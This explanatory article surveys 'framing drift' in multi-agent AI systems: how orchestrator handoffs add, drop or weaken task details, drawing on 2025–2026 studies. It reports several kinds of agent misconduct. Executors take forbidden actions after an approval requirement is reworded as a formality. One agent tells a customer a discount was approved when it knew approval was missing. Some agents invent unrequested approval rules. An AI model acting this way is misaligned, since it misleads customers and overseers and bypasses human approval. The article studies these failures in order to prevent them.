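# Framing drift: how reworded task descriptions change the problem that AI agents solve

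## What it means for a task description to drift

Framing drift is a gradual change in a task's description that leaves AI agents working on a different problem from the original. It arises when agents rewrite a request for one another, whether once or many times, and when a user and an agent revise a request over a long conversation. Each change may be small, such as an added assumption, a missing condition, or a "must" that becomes a "should". The last agent can then solve the problem it was given correctly and still fail to meet the original request.

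### Agents and handoffs

In this field, an agent is a language model that takes several steps, usually with tools such as web search, to carry out a task. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model writes down a thought, chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it judges the task complete. The task description, or specification, is the text from which the model learns what to do.

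Many systems use more than one agent. An orchestrator divides the work and hands out the pieces, and an executor carries out one of them. In a handoff, one agent passes a task, or the state of a half-finished task, to another, usually as newly written text.

The main reason not to forward the original request along with everything else is that long contexts cost more to process and tend to make models less accurate. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants the release years of five books. A single agent piles up web pages about all five in one context, while an orchestrator can give each book to a separate executor and collect five short answers. In the paper's experiments, every executor starts with a fresh context, receives a subtask in the orchestrator's words without seeing the user's request, and sends back only its final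 answer.

Commercial tools work similarly. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that a subagent normally starts without the parent agent's conversation. The parent passes down only a prompt, which must include any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs. (The exception is a "fork", a subagent that copies the conversation so far.) Subagents can also start other subagents, so a request may be rewritten several times before any agent acts on it. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes the same isolation in a team of agents that turns mathematics into computer-checkable form. There the orchestrator can attach background files, such as a list of statements known to be false, with counterexamples. These files help, but the orchestrator still decides what to attach.

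Leaving one word out of a task description can ruin the result. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build AI agents, reports a case where an orchestrator asked a coding agent for a program to review contracts but left out the name of the field that held the uploaded file. The resulting code looked for the file under three plausible names, "content", "data" and "b64". The real name was "file_data", so the program never read the contract.

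A single agent can cause its own task description to drift through compaction, which replaces a long conversation history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Zhu and colleagues point out that if the summary drops a constraint the user stated early on, the error is silent, later steps build on it, and nothing can restore the constraint once the original history is gone.

### Comparing what counts as correct

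Comparing the outputs that would count as correct is a better way to tell whether two descriptions set the same task than comparing their wording. "At least five" and "at most five" set different requirements, though only one word differs. "Find the maximum" shares no words with "tell me which of these is biggest", but they have the same correct answer.

The acceptance set of a description s, written A(s), is the set of all outputs that would count as correct under s. A series of handoffs produces a chain of descriptions s0, s1, ..., sn, where s0 is the original request. The task has changed at step i if A(si) differs from A(s0), however similar the wording. A paraphrase is a rewording that keeps the acceptance set the same, while a near-miss looks almost identical to the original but has a different acceptance set.

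Adding a condition usually shrinks the set of acceptable answers, so some answers the user would have welcomed now count as wrong, while dropping a condition usually enlarges it. The contract-review brief above dropped a condition. It allowed a program to look for the file under any sensible name, but only one name worked in the original task. A substitution can leave no answer that is acceptable under both descriptions.

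Every description is compared with s0, not just with the previous description. If every rewrite preserves the acceptance set exactly, so does the whole chain, but ten rewrites can each pass a loose comparison with the description before it and still end far from s0. A later rewrite can also restore a condition that an earlier one lost, in which case A(s2) equals A(s0) even though A(s1) does not.

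A weakness of this definition is that people can rarely write A(s0) down. Two readers of a request for "a good summary" would disagree about which outputs qualify. When a description is ambiguous, we can reasonably include every output that is correct under some sensible reading. Even so, the definition is mostly a guide to what to look for, and in practice one can only test samples of outputs.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar concept for a chain of messages. Drift is any difference between the intended meaning of the first message and the meaning that the last agent takes from the last message. The test case is an advertising team of three agents. An engineer agent interprets a technical report, a designer agent drafts an advertisement from that interpretation alone, and a product manager agent polishes the draft without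 access to the report. Of the 61 changes classified in the finished advertisements, 32 were omissions and 24 were exaggerations.

However, their definition doesn't distinguish between a text that changed on the way and a text that was fine but that the last agent misread. These two problems need different repairs, so it is useful to separate them. Acceptance sets do this by describing only the text, not the agent's reading of it.

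### A worked example

Suppose a user wants a program that takes a list of numbers and returns the length of its longest strictly increasing subsequence, where the elements need not be adjacent. The user supplies one test, the list [3, 1, 4, 4, 5, 2, 6]. The right answer is 4, the length of 3, 4, 5, 6. No longer subsequence works, because a strictly increasing one can't contain both 3 and 1, both 4s, or 2 with either 4 or 5.

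Now an orchestrator passes the task on and drops the word "strictly". Many readers will still take "increasing" to mean strictly increasing, but some authors use it for sequences that never decrease. Under that reading both 4s count, which gives 3, 4, 4, 5, 6 and an answer of 5. The acceptance set has grown to include programs for either reading. If the next agent resolves the ambiguity by writing "never decreasing", the set shrinks to programs for that reading and excludes every program that was correct for the user.

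A further rewrite, perhaps to make the task friendlier, changes the wording to "the longest stretch that never goes down", which suggests neighbouring elements. In the test list, the longest such stretch is 1, 4, 4, 5, with length 4. The answer is right again only by accident, because allowing ties raised it from 4 to 5 and requiring neighbours lowered it back to 4. The test therefore passes even though the program solves a different problem.

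Two other short lists expose what the original test hides:

| Description | [3, 1, 4, 4, 5, 2, 6] | [2, 2] | [1, 3, 2, 4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest strictly increasing subsequence | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Longest subsequence that never decreases | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Longest stretch that never goes down | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Whether the task has changed can depend on what output the user wants. If the user had wanted only a number for this one list, the first and last descriptions would both have the acceptance set {4}, and by the definition the task would not have changed. That seems right to me, because the user would get the correct number. If the user had also wanted to see the subsequence, the two sets would differ again, because 1, 4, 4, 5 is not strictly increasing.

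### Three different failures

An agent can go wrong in three ways after a task is reworded, and they are easy to confuse because all three produce a wrong answer.

The agent may be inconsistent, behaving differently even though the meaning of the task description stays the same. *PSF-Med* (2026) measures this in medical vision-language models, which answer questions about medical images, by counting how often a rewording that preserves the meaning flips the answer. The rate varied elevenfold between models on the same benchmark. Switching between asking about the presence and the absence of a finding, in ways that kept the meaning, flipped answers most often, while simple word substitutions did so least often.

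Rewording can also change a task's meaning, and the agent then faithfully follows the new text. Stojanovska and colleagues describe a request for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book by Abby Jimenez. The orchestrator, OpenAI's GPT-5, instead asked its executor about a Lord Huron song of the same name. The executor answered 2015, which is correct for the song. Neither a better executor nor a check of the answer against the executor's instructions would have helped.

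Finally, the meaning may change without the agent noticing, so that the agent solves the version it expected. Suppose the user in the worked example does want ties to count and says so, but the agent writes the familiar program for strictly increasing subsequences. The harm depends on where the change came from. If the user made it on purpose, the agent has ignored a real requirement. If an orchestrator made it by mistake, an agent that solves the familiar version may produce what the user wanted, but only by luck.

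Training a model to give the same answer to different wordings, or converting every description to a standard form before work starts, can reduce inconsistency but make missed changes more common. Both methods are safe only if they can tell paraphrases from near-misses, which is hard because the two look so similar. If near-misses are mistakenly included in the training pairs as paraphrases, the model learns to ignore words that matter. A model that ignored wording entirely would be perfectly consistent but would miss every change.

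*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) handles this by measuring the two abilities separately. The models it studies give a score s(I, c) for how well a caption c fits an image I. For a paraphrase c′, the error is the absolute change in score, |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)|, which should be small. For a caption c† with the wrong object, colour or number, the gap s(I, c) − s(I, c†) should be large and positive. A model that gives every caption the same score has a perfect error of zero, but its gap is also zero. These models match captions to images and do not carry out tasks, so the results are weak evidence about agents. But for agents too, a consistency score alone cannot show whether a model has become more stable under rewording or just less sensitive to changes in meaning.

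### Names in the literature

"Framing drift" has no settled definition in the literature. The relevant research appears under several other names, which overlap and sometimes conflict.

Huang and colleagues use the term "semantic drift" for a change in the meaning of a message as it passes from agent to agent. It is the closest match to framing drift.

Loss of constraints is narrower and concerns only the rules attached to a task. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calls it constraint drift. In one of the paper's examples, an instruction not to delete files outside the "auth" folder becomes "clean up irrelevant files". A rule can also stay in the text but no longer be treated as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies one such case, in which a handoff mentions a missing approval but describes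 it as a formality.

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. In its basic set-up, the goal stated in the agent's instructions stays fixed and only the agent's behaviour changes, so the acceptance set stays the same. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in the same way for agents that take over another agent's history.

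Problem drift occurs when a discussion among agents moves away from the problem they started with. In *Stay Focused*, Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025) detect it from falling scores over successive rounds of debate rather than from the wording, so a debate can count as drifting even if every agent could still state the question correctly.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines intent drift as the continued influence of instructions that the user has replaced or withdrawn. In this case, the user legitimately changes the task and the agent fails to adjust.

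Other authors use these names differently. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, say that goal drift occurs when a temporary subgoal comes to dominate the overall goal, for example when an agent keeps searching for a fact it has already found. *Mimosa Framework* (2026) uses "semantic drift" for what others call goal drift. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) uses "behavioral drift" when an agent loses sight of its initial goal.

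Definitions conflict most sharply over intent drift. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* (2026), which tests models that turn conversations into database queries, uses "user intent drift" to mean that the user has changed their mind. It treats the request as a set of commitments, and drift occurs when the later set is missing at least one earlier commitment. An agent can handle this kind of drift perfectly, whereas Zhang and colleagues define intent drift as the agent's mistake.

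## What an agent adds when it passes a task on

The simplest case of framing drift is a single delegation, in which one agent rewrites part of a request and another acts on the new text.

### The steps of a delegation

Stojanovska and colleagues built a minimal version of this process, in which the orchestrator and the executor are separate copies of the same model. The orchestrator reads the user's whole request. Its only tool sends a prompt to an executor, so it cannot search the web. Its instructions are to break the problem into the smallest possible parts, make each part self-contained, delegate the parts and combine the answers.

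The orchestrator then writes a prompt for each part. Each executor starts with a fresh context that contains only its prompt and a short standing instruction. It can search the web and open pages, but the orchestrator receives only its final answer, and the executors have no access to one another's work.

The instruction to make each part self-contained is sensible, but it encourages the orchestrator to add information. One request in the experiments reads "Determine the release year for each of the following", followed by five titles. A reader who sees all five can probably tell that they are books, but an executor that receives only one may not be able to. The orchestrator therefore has to say what kind of work it is or leave the title ambiguous.

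Commercial tools follow the same outline with some differences. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of the source code of coding agents, found five that can start subagents. In one of them, Codex CLI, the model decides when to start a subagent and what task to give it. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, a subagent normally also receives the project's file of standing instructions, so the rules in that file reach it even if the parent's prompt omits them. The parent may summarise the subagent's report before the user sees it, so the report's wording can change too.

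### Accuracy with and without delegation

*Lost in Delegation* tested four models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, and the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. The requests were for the release years of books, the ages at which Nobel laureates won, countries' GDP growth and the launch years of products, and most covered several facts at once. Some facts were older than the models' training cutoff, the date when their training data ends. The others dated from 2025 or 2026, so the models had to look them up.

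Each model worked in four ways. It answered from memory, searched the web as a single agent, delegated every part (forced delegation), or delegated only the parts it could not answer itself (optional delegation). The score for a request is the share of its items that the model got right. These are the averages across models and datasets:

| Setup | Facts before the cutoff | Facts after the cutoff |
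|---|---|---|
| No tools | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation made little difference on average for older facts, but it lowered scores by 9 to 11 percentage points for newer ones, even though the delegating setups could run more searches. For five books, a single agent could run 10 searches, while an orchestrator could make 10 executor calls with two searches each.

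Across four models, four datasets and two periods, optional delegation did worse than the single agent in 22 of 32 comparisons, better in 7 and equally well in 3. Forced delegation did worse in 21, better in 10 and equally well in 1.

These counts treat small and large differences alike, and some of the differences could be noise, since the results for new books come from only 20 requests. The drop is clearest for GPT-5, whose accuracy on new books fell from 0.91 as a single agent to 0.60 with forced delegation and 0.52 with optional delegation. Neither delegation result's confidence interval overlaps with the single agent's. Claude's drop from 0.90 to 0.81 with forced delegation is much less certain. Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of its eight conditions, by as much as 25 points on new products.

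### Details supplied from memory

Part of the explanation is that orchestrators add details the user never gave. For the book requests, Stojanovska and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compare the first prompt about each book with the original request and list any words that narrowed or changed which work was meant. The common additions were the medium (such as "novel" or "song") and the author. When forced to delegate, GPT-5 named a medium in up to 98% of its prompts about older books. Single agents also added such details to their search queries, but less often.

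The next table gives the percentage of added media that were correct. "Old" and "new" mean before and after the cutoff.

| Model | Single agent, old | Single agent, new | Forced, old | Forced, new | Optional, old | Optional, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91 | 63 | 93 | 6 | 76 | 4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 28 | 58 | 21 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen3-30B | 82 | no figure | 69 | 22 | 81 | 53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

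Similarly, when orchestrators added an author's name, it was usually right for older books but always wrong for new ones.

The percentages are shares of the additions, not of all the prompts. GPT-5 added authors much less often for new books than for old ones, and Claude's zeros could come from just a few cases. GPT-5's drop from 93% to 6% is still striking.

A drop like this is unsurprising. If a book came out after the model's training data ends, any work in that data with the same title is probably a different one. The same habit that correctly labels *To Kill a Mockingbird* as a novel by Harper Lee will then mislabel the new book. The model may not detect the error, because both titles match works in its training data.

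### A book that became a song

A user's request to GPT-5 named *The Night We Met*, a 2026 book, but didn't say that it was a book or who wrote it. GPT-5 supplied a medium and an artist from memory, mistaking the book for a Lord Huron song.

The two questions have no acceptable answer in common, since the answer is 2026 for the book and 2015 for the song. When the executor returned 2015, nothing suggested to the orchestrator that it had the wrong work in mind, because 2015 was a plausible year for the song.

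The paper's other example is *The Calamity Club*, a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The task GPT-5 passed to the executor was to find the release year of the most notable film or short film with exactly that title. The correct book appeared in the executor's search results three times, but the executor guessed 1913 and the orchestrator adopted that answer. The executor's only description of the task said "film", so a book would have looked irrelevant. The orchestrator had the original list of titles but did not receive the search results, which contained evidence of the mistake.

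### Why a single agent recovers more easily

Agents working alone also make bad guesses. More than a third of the media that GPT-5 added to its own searches for new books were wrong. But the user's request is still in the agent's context when the results come back, so the agent can drop the guess in its next query.

Single agents also did better when a website refused access to a page. They got about 73% of the affected items right, compared with 54% under forced delegation and 52% under optional delegation. This is not a controlled comparison, because the setups were refused access on different sets of items, but it fits the idea that an agent recovers better when it can see what went wrong.

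An orchestrator can delegate the question again, but the new executor starts from scratch, and if the new prompt repeats the wrong assumption, the new search will too. Orchestrators in the experiment were also not very good at choosing when to re-delegate. They re-delegated 6.4% of tasks after a correct answer about older facts, and 8.8% after a correct answer about newer ones. Sometimes they overruled the executor with an answer from their own memory. One executor correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator rejected that date because it recalled 2022.

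### How much of the loss comes from additions

*Lost in Delegation* does not estimate how much of the lost accuracy comes from added assumptions, but there is good reason to think they account for well under all of it. The paper measured added authors and media only for books, while the largest loss was on GDP growth, where GPT-5's accuracy on recent figures fell from 0.89 as a single agent to 0.35 with forced delegation. A question that specifies a country and a year leaves little room for confusion about what the user means.

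Lost error messages are a more likely cause there. In one case, the orchestrator told its executor to use the World Bank's website. The site blocked access, but the executor did not report this, and the orchestrator sent further requests that were blocked too. The orchestrator had added the World Bank to the task, which was reasonable because the paper takes its correct answers from there. The addition did harm only because the page would not open.

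With forced delegation, GPT-5's accuracy on recent GDP figures rose from 0.35 to 0.44 when the researchers told executors to report inaccessible pages, but it was still far below the single agent's. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's accuracy from 0.73 to 0.64. When delegation was optional, orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory, sometimes wrongly.

The evidence about additions also depends on how accurately a language model identified them, and the researchers do not report checking its judgments against their own. They did check a different automatic judge, which decided whether two searches were the same. It matched the majority view of three of the researchers in 97% of cases.

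It's also unclear how far the results extend, because the tasks are lookups with short, definite answers and all four models date from 2025. A newer model will still encounter titles from after its training cutoff, though it might be better at recognizing them as unfamiliar.

### Additions that help

Banning additions would be a poor remedy because some of them help the executor. For the book *Sebring*, the orchestrator named the author, Kristen Ashley, which helped the executor pick out the right work from everything else called Sebring. Asking the user would avoid guessing at such details, but these orchestrators had no tool for that.

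Additions can also change what the user wants done, rather than which object they mean. *WeFair* (2026), which studies the rewriting of search queries for short videos, describes a user who types "crepe cake". The user's recent history suggests an interest in videos of people eating, so adding "eating videos" helps. Older history includes recipe tutorials, so "how to make" has some support, but it turns the search into a different task. Nothing in the history supports "dairy-free", which adds a requirement. Checking whether the context supports an addition would catch "dairy-free" but not "how to make".

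Ruan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AOrchestra*, argue for adding more. Their orchestrator writes an instruction for each executor, selects background for it from the work so far, and chooses its tools and model. The executor works only from the instruction and the selected background. With Gemini 3 Flash, the system solved 80% of the tasks on the first attempt in GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The best other system using that model solved 66%. The systems differ in more than their handoffs, so the gap doesn't measure the value of background alone.

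Still, the contrast with the book requests suggests a distinction between what an agent has observed during the task and what it remembers. An orchestrator that passes on a file path or an earlier result is adding something it observed, whereas GPT-5 added "song" from memory without checking whether the memory applied.

### Newer models and coding agents

The available studies of newer models compare delegation with single agents or look for missing and misplaced information. They do not count invented details, so they cannot show whether newer models improve on the 4 to 6% figure for GPT-5.

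Whether delegation helps still varies by model. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 166 office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 did worse with delegation than alone, while most of the open-weight models did better. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max each gained about 10 percentage points. In more than half of the cases where delegation turned a success into a failure, the cause was a subagent's failure that passed up to the main agent. *MS-Eval* does not report how many of those failures began with a badly worded prompt.

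Whether subagents help also depends on the kind of task. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with three existing multi-agent methods. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the single agent solved 77% of a set of command-line tasks, and the multi-agent methods solved 69 to 73%. But on everyday assistant tasks, the single agent scored 62 and the multi-agent methods scored 63 to 67. The paper's explanation is that subagents work best when the parts of a task have few links between them. In a tightly connected coding task, a subagent's prompt has to include much more of the earlier work.

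*Jas* (2026), a report on building software with Claude Code, describes the same difficulty. Subagents were useful for tasks like finding every place where the code uses a symbol. They did badly when they could not tell why the existing code was written as it was, and they repeatedly flagged a correct pattern as a bug. This is only one project, but it shows an executor filling a gap in its brief with its own assumption.

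The prompts that agents write for other agents are often poor. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren et al., 2026) gave 33 models a list of roles and a shuffled set of facts and instructions, and asked them to give each role exactly what it needed. The models only assigned the pieces in half of the trials, and wrote the prompts in the other half. GPT-5.5 got every role right in 62% of trials and Claude Fable 5 in 31%, while the average was 17%. Depending on the workflow and the role, models left out shared background for 12 to 45% of the roles that needed it. They also passed on irrelevant material, including advice about how to write prompts.

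The test is strict because one misplaced piece fails the whole trial, and the automatic scorer can reject a good paraphrase. It also checks only the prompts, so it doesn't show how many of these errors would have spoiled the work.

*AppSci-Bench* does follow the errors through to the finished program. The missing field name in its contract-review example was one of 29 such losses in 292 builds, or about 10%. All 29 were among the 126 builds that had to read an attached file. The rate depended heavily on the model:

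| Orchestrator and coding agent | Builds that lost the field name, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8 |

In the contract-review task, builds that lost the name scored 0.18 on average, compared with 0.44 for the rest. The researchers also ran Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in coding tools where the same agent reads the specification and writes the code. None of those builds failed to read an attachment. These results are encouraging for the strongest models, but they cover only one easily checked detail. The orchestrators may also have lost domain rules or the user's answers to questions, which are much harder to trace in the finished code.

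## How a requirement turns into a suggestion

The field name in the contract-review example disappeared from the brief. In the missing-approval case from Sun and colleagues, the requirement stays in the text but no longer determines what the next agent does.

A user wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. The summary contains non-public information, so it needs a security review before anyone shares it outside the company. It hasn't been approved, and a reviewer agent correctly flags this as a reason to stop. The handoff to the executor agent describes the approval as "a formality that will be completed after". The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests that the summary be sent anyway.

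The acceptance set has grown here because the handoff allows the summary to be sent without approval, which the original description did not. Searching the handoff for the word "approval" would not reveal the change.

### Availability and force

Sun and colleagues separate two properties of a handoff. Information is available if the next agent can still find it in the text. It keeps its force if it still restricts what that agent may do. (The paper's terms are "semantic availability" and "operational preservation".)

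A blocking condition has four parts. The stop status marks an action as off limits for now, in this case sending the vendor summary. The prerequisite is what has to happen first, which here is the missing approval. The responsible authority is whoever can make that happen, here the security reviewers. The fallback is what the agent may do in the meantime, which is to ask the reviewers for approval. Calling the approval a formality leaves the prerequisite in the text but removes the stop status.

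### Five ways to weaken a condition

To measure how often this happens, the researchers ran 1,296 episodes of invented office tasks, such as exporting customer data or changing audit logs. They used six model configurations: four models in one setting each, and DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without extended reasoning.

Each episode has three steps. First, a reviewer with access to everything identifies the blocking condition, which it did correctly in all 1,296 episodes. A model then writes the handoff, and an executor that can't see the full policy or the approval records chooses from a fixed list of actions. When the handoff included the condition unchanged, the condition always remained a requirement, and no executor took a forbidden action.

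The other handoffs came from five kinds of transformation:

- **Compression** shortens the record. In one example, the summary left out that an approval was not transferable, so the approval for one ticket carried over to a copy of it.
- **Plan assimilation** puts a plan or deadline ahead of the condition, which then reads like an adjustment to work already under way.
- **Convergence** repeats that everyone agrees or that the risk is low, until an objection looks like part of the consensus.
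- **Ownership deferral** leaves an unresolved approval to whoever comes next, without naming who is responsible for it.
- **Precedent substitution** treats a similar past case as if it were permission for the current one.

These are the results for the main conditions:

| Transformation | Conditions weakened or lost (%) | Forbidden actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Multihop compression | 97.2 | 31.9 |
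| Ownership deferral | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Convergence, repeated low-risk framing | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Plan assimilation | 65.3 | 29.2 |
| Precedent substitution | 38.3 | 24.2 |
| Convergence, consensus framing | 35.0 | 25.0 |
| Compression that keeps the record's structure | 27.8 | 0.0 |

"Multihop" is a little misleading, because one model wrote all the stages in a single response, which differs from a real chain of rewriting.

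The middle column also covers more than requirements that became suggestions. A condition counts as weakened if the handoff played it down or left out parts that the next agent needed. Multihop compression dropped the prerequisite in 73.6% of episodes, so omission accounts for much of its 97.2%.

### Why more damage did not mean more forbidden actions

Multihop compression damaged more handoffs than ownership deferral did but led to about half as many forbidden actions. The damage column describes the handoff text, while the forbidden-action column describes what a particular executor did after reading it.

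A damaged handoff may still keep the executor from taking a forbidden action. In a condition called "restart state", half of the handoffs were damaged, but none of them lost the fallback. Only 1.4% of executors took a forbidden action, perhaps because the text still included a safe option.

The kind of damage probably matters too. A compressed handoff mostly leaves information out, while ownership deferral can give the executor a reason to go ahead. In one example, the deferral left a memory note in place as apparent authorization. This explanation fits the numbers, but the experiment doesn't test it.

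The second column also depends on the executor's instructions, which were to treat the handoff as authoritative and to stop for an explicit block but not for a caveat. An executor that read "a formality" and went ahead was therefore following its instructions. A more suspicious executor would have produced lower numbers from the same texts.

A different choice of models would too. Judging by the per-model rates, DeepSeek V4 Pro's two configurations account for about 80% of the forbidden actions. GPT-5.4-mini took none, even though 22.7% of its episodes had a weakened condition.

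### Repairing the text or checking permission

In a further experiment, Sun and colleagues ran each of 64 damaged handoffs through two executor set-ups, giving 128 runs per row below. In some runs they restored parts of the condition, and in others they changed only the executor's instructions or the permission information it could see. "Recognized" means the executor reported that a block applied.

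| Change | Block recognized (%) | Forbidden actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 85.2 |
| Restore all four parts | 99.2 | 0.0 |
| Restore all except the stop status | 40.6 | 7.0 |
| Restore all except the prerequisite | 90.6 | 0.0 |
| Same text, prompt to check for visible authorization | 77.3 | 1.6 |
| Same text, result of a permission lookup supplied | 82.8 | 0.0 |

Restoring everything except the authority also brought forbidden actions to zero, as did restoring everything except the fallback. Some forbidden actions remained only when the stop status was left out.

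A separate test added one part at a time to newly written handoffs. With no repair, executors took a forbidden action in 81.2% of episodes. Adding only the stop status reduced that to zero, while adding only the prerequisite reduced it only to 73.4%. This is the clearest evidence that availability and force are different, because every handoff in the prerequisite-only group stated what was missing and most executors went ahead anyway.

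The other two parts were surprisingly effective alone. Adding only the authority left the rate of forbidden actions at 21.9%, and adding only the fallback left it at 10.9%. However, the fallback repair could also replace the handoff's recommended action with a safe one, which helped lower the rate.

These repairs show what an executor does with a correct text, but producing that text is harder. The researchers copied the missing parts from the task's own record. A working system would first have to notice that something was wrong, and would then need access to that record or to the original request.

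### What a safe final action can hide

The permission check did not change any of the handoffs. By the paper's measure, 95.3% of them were still damaged, although executors now took almost no forbidden actions. Someone who looked only at the final actions would conclude that the check worked about as well as the full repair.

It had for that one decision, but the damaged text may stay in the record, where another agent could read it while planning later work. The experiment did not include a second reader. However, executors given the same 64 texts without being told to check took the forbidden action 85.2% of the time.

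It is reasonable to care more about the check than about the handoff's wording, because the check works even if the handoff is wrong, and a live lookup can reflect permissions that changed after someone wrote the handoff. Relying on wording alone would be reckless for an action that can't be undone. But a permission system covers only the rules that someone has entered into it. A user's request to keep the client's name out of the summary won't be among them, so for requirements like that the text may be the only protection.

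Testing a system therefore requires measuring both the final action, which shows whether harm occurred this time, and the handoff, which shows how much the result depended on a later safeguard.

### The discount that nobody approved

Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, study a longer office workflow in which the main problem is lost uncertainty. In a meeting, a finance manager says they are personally inclined to support an 18% discount for a customer. Only the pricing committee can approve the discount, but it wasn't at the meeting and has received no request.

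Agents in six roles then handle the deal, writing a summary, an entry in the customer database, a sales forecast and an email to the customer. Only the first agent sees the meeting transcript. The researchers ran this 150 times with ten models, and a language model judged each document.

The agents dropped the manager's uncertainty first. It was missing from 137 (93.8%) of the 146 first summaries that the judge assessed. They got the scope of the deal wrong in only 0 to 3.3% of documents, depending on the step. The agents could copy the terms of the offer almost perfectly and still leave out that it was one person's opinion.

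Errors about whether anyone had approved the discount appeared in 2.1% of the first summaries but in 28.7% of the database entries. The database form offers four status values, and none of them means that one manager likes the idea but the committee hasn't seen it, so even an agent with an accurate summary had to pick a value that didn't fit. The form's note field holds only 200 characters.

Adding more fields to the form did not fix this by itself. With the extra fields, 12 of 30 runs ended in a wrong email, compared with 9 of 30 with the standard form. The difference could easily be chance, but it doesn't support the idea that extra structure alone helps.

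Of the 150 runs, 38 (25.3%) ended with an email that misstated whether the company had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. Yet in 89.3% of runs, at least one document stated that approval was missing or had not been requested, so the availability of the information was again not the main problem. In the 50 runs where the database entry and the deal summary disagreed, the agent that merged them chose the version that made the stronger commitment 41 times. It never pointed out the contradiction. In one run, an agent recognized that approval was missing and later sent the customer an email claiming the discount had been approved.

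Telling agents to prefer the less committal version reduced the wrong emails from 9 to 5 of 30, without reducing the total number sent. Requiring agents to query the approver brought the approver into 29 of 30 runs, but 7 wrong emails still went out, possibly because nobody reconciled the reply with documents already written.

Here too, errors were more common than the final outputs show. False or distorted information appeared during 96 of the 150 runs, and later steps caught it in 60 of them before it reached the customer. Of those 60 catches, 35 happened when the sales agent decided whether to send the email, so the workflow depended heavily on that one step. After the researchers strengthened that check, 3 of 20 new runs still ended in a wrong email.

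### Which parts of a message are fragile

The 93.8% figure comes from repeated runs of one story about one discount, so it is weak evidence about hedges in general. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence. Five models paraphrased single sentences, and a language model judged whether each paraphrase sounded more or less certain than the original. Certainty changed in 37.5 to 64% of paraphrases of scientific findings and in 24 to 38% of those from radiology reports. Across the paper's rewriting tasks, most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise the certainty as to lower it.

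These rates are well below 93.8%, but paraphrasing a sentence should be easier than condensing a meeting. Human readers also often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

Limits on how information may be used are also easily weakened or lost in a handoff. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios for *Facts Without Rules* in which some facts come with a limit, such as "for the scheduler only". Another model scored how well each fact and each limit survived a handoff, from 0 (gone) to 1 (word for word). When handoffs were capped at 25 words, the average score for limits fell from 0.95 to 0.69 with GPT-5-mini and from 0.92 to 0.56 with Qwen3-32B. The scores for facts stayed above 0.97.

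Tight length limits seem to remove restrictions more often than they weaken them. Under the 25-word cap, 25 to 39% of the restrictions disappeared completely across three models, while only 1 to 7% survived in a weakened form. In the vendor example, the weakening came with a deadline and had little to do with length.

Wang and colleagues relabelled the same text from "context" to "instructions", and the average score changed by no more than about 0.07 in either direction. This gives little support to the idea that models drop these limits because they look like commentary rather than content.

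They also tested how strongly a limit has to be worded before the next agent respects it. The table shows how many of 48 outputs revealed the protected information:

| Wording of the limit | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No limit stated | 44 | 38 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 |
| "Please consider not disclosing" | 6 | 5 |
| States that the information is confidential | 2 | 2 |
| Tells the agent not to disclose it | 2 | 2 |

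The large drop comes between the second and third rows. "Please consider not disclosing" is only a suggestion, but it names the action to avoid, and agents mostly complied. "Use discretion" leaves them to work out what to be discreet about. So replacing "must" with "should" may do less harm than no longer naming the particular action required. The stop status result also suggests this.

Vague wording can also make agents too cautious. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found that agents sometimes invented approval requirements in the summaries they wrote for themselves during compaction. The agents' instructions included the sentence "Some actions need approval", which Chu replaced with one explaining that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval. On new tasks, the share of summaries with an unsupported restriction fell from 1.8% to 0.3%, and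 the agents requested necessary approvals about as often as before.

### How common this is in ordinary use

Sun and colleagues chose conditions likely to weaken a requirement, such as pressure from a deadline or an existing plan, and measured how much it weakened. So the high rates in their experiment aren't an estimate of how often ordinary handoffs fail.

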